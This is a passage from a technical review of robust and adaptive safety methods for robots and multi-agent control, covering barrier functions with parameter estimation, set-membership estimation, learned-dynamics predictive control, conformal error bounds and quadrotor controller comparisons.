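To see how their method works, let the robot drive towards the wall at speed v while a constant push θ, between 0 and 0.5 m/s, adds to its speed. Then dh/dt = −v − θ. Lopez and colleagues subtract a penalty for the error in the estimate θ̂:

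H = h − (θ̂ − θ)²/(2γ)

If the estimate follows dθ̂/dt = γ, the unknown θ cancels and dH/dt = −v − θ̂. The filter cannot compute H, but the error is at most 0.5, so H is at least h − 0.125/γ. With a rate of 1 per second, the filter therefore requires

v ≤ h − 0.125/γ − θ̂

This keeps H from becoming negative, and since h is never smaller than H, the robot stays safe. The extra margin is 12.5 centimetres for γ = 1 and 50 centimetres for γ = 0.25. Faster adaptation reduces conservatism, but it can again excite unmodelled dynamics, as in Rohrs's example.

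In this simple case, the update rule raises the estimate until projection stops it at 0.5, the worst value, without comparing predictions with measurements. With γ = 1, the robot must then obey v ≤ h − 0.625, slightly stricter than the fixed robust filter's v ≤ h − 0.5. The improvement has to come from set-membership estimation, which Lopez and colleagues add. If the robot measures its approach speed to within 0.05 m/s, the remaining interval for θ is at most 0.1 wide. For an interval from 0.1 to 0.2, the condition is never stricter than v ≤ h − 0.205.

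Their own example shows the same pattern in a simulated aircraft that had to fly a half loop without exceeding a pitch rate of 50 degrees per second, with two of its aerodynamic constants unknown. The robust adaptive filter alone was about as conservative as a modified version of the earlier adaptive filter, but it avoided that filter's rapid switching of the controls. With set-membership estimation added, the aircraft used 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate, and the uncertainty in the two constants fell by 63.0% and 90.5%. On a gentler manoeuvre, the uncertainty fell by only 16.5% and 77.3%, because the motion provided less information about the first constant.

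Lopez and colleagues left external disturbances to future work, so their proof covers a constant force but not a changing one, such as a gust of wind. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) extended the combination to nonlinear systems whose actuator strength is also uncertain. Its controller guarantees stability and safety while the set of possible parameter values shrinks.

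### When the true value drops out of the set

Set-membership estimation never readmits a value that it has eliminated, so a single disturbance outside the bound can permanently rule out the true value. Suppose a gust of 0.3 hits the vehicle on its first step from 0.9. The measurement then seems to place a between 2.02 and 2.24, which excludes the true value of 1.8. If the next step is calm, its measurement places a between 1.68 and 1.92. No value fits both steps, so the controller no longer has a set to plan with.

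A second learning agent can have the same effect without any gust. Suppose the two steering controllers of the sixth section use set-membership estimation, again assuming disturbances of up to 0.1, and the vehicle starts at an offset of 0.3. In the first step, each controller finds that its effective coefficient lies between 1.07 and 1.73, and sets its gain to 1.4. This changes the plant that the other controller faces, and the second step gives values between −0.24 and 0.24. The two ranges don't overlap, so the set is empty again.

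A designer can avoid this by widening the set before every step by the most the parameter could have changed. Köhler and colleagues discuss extending their method to such time-varying parameters. Widening the set works well for a battery that slowly loses power. But if another agent can change its gain by 1.4 in a single step, the widening cancels almost everything the controller has learned.

### Planning for what the data will reveal

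Most robust adaptive planners assume that uncertainty will stay the same throughout the plan, which can rule out safe plans. For example, if the vehicle starts at 0.5 and a is between 0 and 2.4, the next offset is at most 0.7. If the planner assumes that a stays this uncertain, its bound grows to 0.94 and then to 1.23, past the kerb. But measuring the offset after the first step will determine a to within 0.2, regardless of the wind. The planner can therefore calculate, before the vehicle moves, that the second offset cannot exceed 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.24.

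*Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) presents a planner for nonlinear robots that makes this calculation. It can predict how small the parameter set will become because that depends on the planned path and the disturbance bound, not on future sensor readings. The planner also accounts for the same gust both pushing the robot and distorting the parameter estimate. Adding the worst case for each effect separately would make the tube too wide, because the worst cases cannot all happen at once.

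This is a step towards dual control, Feldbaum's problem of choosing actions partly for the information they provide. The planner can include a term that rewards informative paths. In one simulation, a quadrotor estimated an unknown wind, and disturbances were weaker at higher altitude. With the extra term, the quadrotor climbed, estimated the wind more accurately, and finished an average of 1.2 centimetres from its goal, compared with 3.4 centimetres without the term.

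Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a plan satisfies every constraint for all parameters in the starting set and all disturbances within the bound. They also describe how to add a terminal set so that the guarantee can continue to hold as the robot replans. The proof still requires a model of known form, constant parameters and a valid first plan.

Computing time had been a major obstacle. On a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with 50 milliseconds available per step, the new planner needed a median of 5.5 milliseconds, compared with 188 and 887 for two earlier robust adaptive planners. Some of the gain comes from software that runs many calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. The earlier planners ended with smaller parameter sets but used more control effort.

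In the largest test, a simulated four-legged robot with 61 state variables and unknown damping in eight joints had to walk past an obstacle. It succeeded in 38 of 40 runs with adaptation, but remained stable in only 24 of 40 when the same planning method ran without it. The median computing time was 16 of the 32 milliseconds available. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately made the model errors larger than the assumed bounds, so the proof does not cover these runs. The estimates stayed close to the true values because the estimator can move its set of possible values as well as shrink it.

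They also flew a real Crazyflie with a wrong initial estimate of how strongly its motors accelerate it. It reached its goal in all 15 runs. It lost height at first because the planned thrust was too low, and recovered after the estimate converged at around 0.55 seconds.

### A neural network in place of the equations

All these methods require the system's equations to be known except for some constants. Wang, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DeepSafeMPC* that neither robust nor adaptive control suits complex multi-agent systems, because robust control concentrates on linear models and adaptive control has a limited ability to handle uncertainty. They propose learning the dynamics instead.

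The method uses a multi-agent version of PPO to train a policy for each agent, and these policies produce initial actions. A central neural network predicts the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and repeats this for several steps. A model predictive controller then adjusts the actions to reduce the predicted safety cost.

The network takes every agent's action as an input, so a change in one agent's policy does not make the model wrong. But one computer has to observe the whole system and choose every action, so the method cannot be used for a car driving among cars that other people control.

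Each experiment also had two agents control different parts of a single simulated body, such as the joints of a running robot, rather than separate machines. With the predictive controller, the safety cost fell from over 900 to about 600.

The paper defines the cost in two ways, so it is hard to tell how much safer this made the robot. The main text uses the robot's speed, so a robot can lower its cost by moving more slowly, and the comparison does not show how much reward it loses by doing so. The appendix counts one unit for every step on which the speed exceeds a limit, so a cost of 600 means 600 steps above the limit. Under either definition, the method reduces violations but does not eliminate them.

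The paper proves that the difference between the trained network and an ideal network of the same form stays bounded. This does not show that the robot is safe, because even the ideal network might predict the real dynamics poorly, and no step of the proof connects the prediction error to a constraint. In the experiments, the error for a single step fell below 0.0015, but such errors can accumulate over a longer plan. If the plant amplifies every deviation by a factor of 1.8 per step, as in the lane example, an error of 0.0015 at each step adds up to 0.67 after ten steps.

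The criticism of robust control fits classical H-infinity design better than the field as a whole. Brunke and colleagues also describe robust control as largely limited to linear systems, but they add that it extends to a linear model with a bounded nonlinear error. Köhler and colleagues list several kinds of robust predictive control for nonlinear plants, and reachability analysis covers general nonlinear dynamics but requires heavy computation. Wang and colleagues support their claim by citing work that uses robust barrier functions, which do not require a linear plant.

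Wang and colleagues' point about adaptive control is stronger, since classical update rules need a model with a known form and unknown constants. But their DeepSafeMPC does not represent uncertainty. They leave that to future work, along with safety constraints during training. Without an estimate of the network's error, there is no way to tell how much safety margin the controller needs.

### Error bounds for black-box predictors

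Conformal methods can bound the error of any predictor, including a neural network whose inner workings are unknown. In the basic version, an engineer records the predictor's errors on past cases, for example 99 of them. The next error will then be no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error with probability at least 95%. This guarantee holds only if the new case resembles the old ones statistically, which may stop being true once people react to the robot.

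Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, use a version that makes no such statistical assumption. Their robot predicts how pedestrians will move and filters its actions with a barrier condition based on the predictions. The condition includes an adjustable number λ, and a lower λ makes it stricter. At regular intervals, the robot compares the predictions with what the pedestrians actually did and updates

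λ_new = λ + η(ε − loss)

The loss is positive if the condition was looser than the true one and negative if it was stricter. The designer chooses the target ε and the step size η. The method works like an adaptive controller that tunes one parameter to keep the average loss near ε.

Under the theorem, the average loss exceeds ε by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. This holds for any sequence of movements, even if pedestrians react to the robot or try to mislead it. The proof requires that prediction errors have an upper limit, which the robot need not know, and that the filter always finds a permitted action.

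This generality comes with a weak guarantee. The average can meet its target even if the method is very loose at one moment after being overly strict at many others, and a collision may happen then. Huriot and Sibai state that their method does not guarantee collision avoidance.

They tested it on video recordings of pedestrians at Stanford University, into which they inserted a simulated robot. The results for one scene were:

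| Filter | Video frames in collision | Time to reach the goal (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, learned predictor | 14 | 13.9 |
| No adaptation, perfect predictions | 13 | 13.9 |
| Adaptation, target 0.4 | 18 | 14.6 |
| Adaptation, target 0.2 | 0 | 18.6 |
| Adaptation, target 0 | 4 | 19.2 |
| Adaptation, target −0.2 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Adaptation, target −0.4 | 0 | 19.2 |

Even perfect predictions did not prevent collisions, because the robot did not follow the filter's speed commands exactly. A strict target left enough room for this error too, but made the trip 38% longer. In a second scene with a target of −0.25, the robot was still in collision for two to six frames with the adaptive filter, compared with 13 without adaptation. The people in the recordings could not see the simulated robot, so the tests do not show what happens when pedestrians react.

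### Different controllers on the same task

Direct comparisons are rare, and most of them use a single small drone. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, ran seven controllers in one simulator. Without disturbances or model errors, all of them completed every flight, with these average errors:

| Controller | Type | Position error (cm) | Heading error (degrees) |
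|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Fixed | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Model predictive | Fixed | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Geometric adaptive | Adaptive | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Geometric with L1 | Adaptive | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Model predictive with L1 | Adaptive | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Incremental dynamic inversion | Adaptive | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Neural network trained to adapt | Learned | 4.6 | 14.0 |

The controllers performed differently when Zhang and colleagues attached off-centre payloads to the drone, raising the maximum weight in steps to twice the drone's own. The fixed geometric controller became much worse, while the dynamic inversion controller and the neural network kept high success rates. In gusty wind of up to 5 m/s, however, the two fixed controllers and the predictive controller with L1 adaptation completed every flight, although their errors grew as the wind strengthened.

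The test shows what adaptation adds to a standard fixed controller. It did not include a robust fixed controller designed for a stated bound on the payload, so it leaves open whether one could have handled the same weight.

*Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three learned policies. The first trains without disturbances. The second, which the paper calls robust, trains with random torques and random forces of up to 0.1 newtons. This is domain randomisation, which gives no worst-case guarantee. The third trains under the same disturbances but receives their true values as extra inputs. A real drone cannot measure these values directly, so the third policy shows the best performance that adaptation could be expected to reach.

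Tuning can distort any such ranking. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) notes that many researchers now assume learned controllers fly better than classical ones, though few studies have compared them systematically. The two communities prepare controllers for tests differently, and a classical controller may lose only because it was poorly tuned. For example, a policy might train for millions of steps on the exact score used in the comparison, while an engineer tunes the classical controller by hand in an afternoon.

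The comparison on Srinivasan and colleagues' four-legged robot is cleaner, because the two planners used the same method and differed mainly in whether they adapted. In the quadrotor landings described in the fifth section, the policy that had learned to adapt did best within its training range, but the classical adaptive layer did best after an unfamiliar propeller fault.
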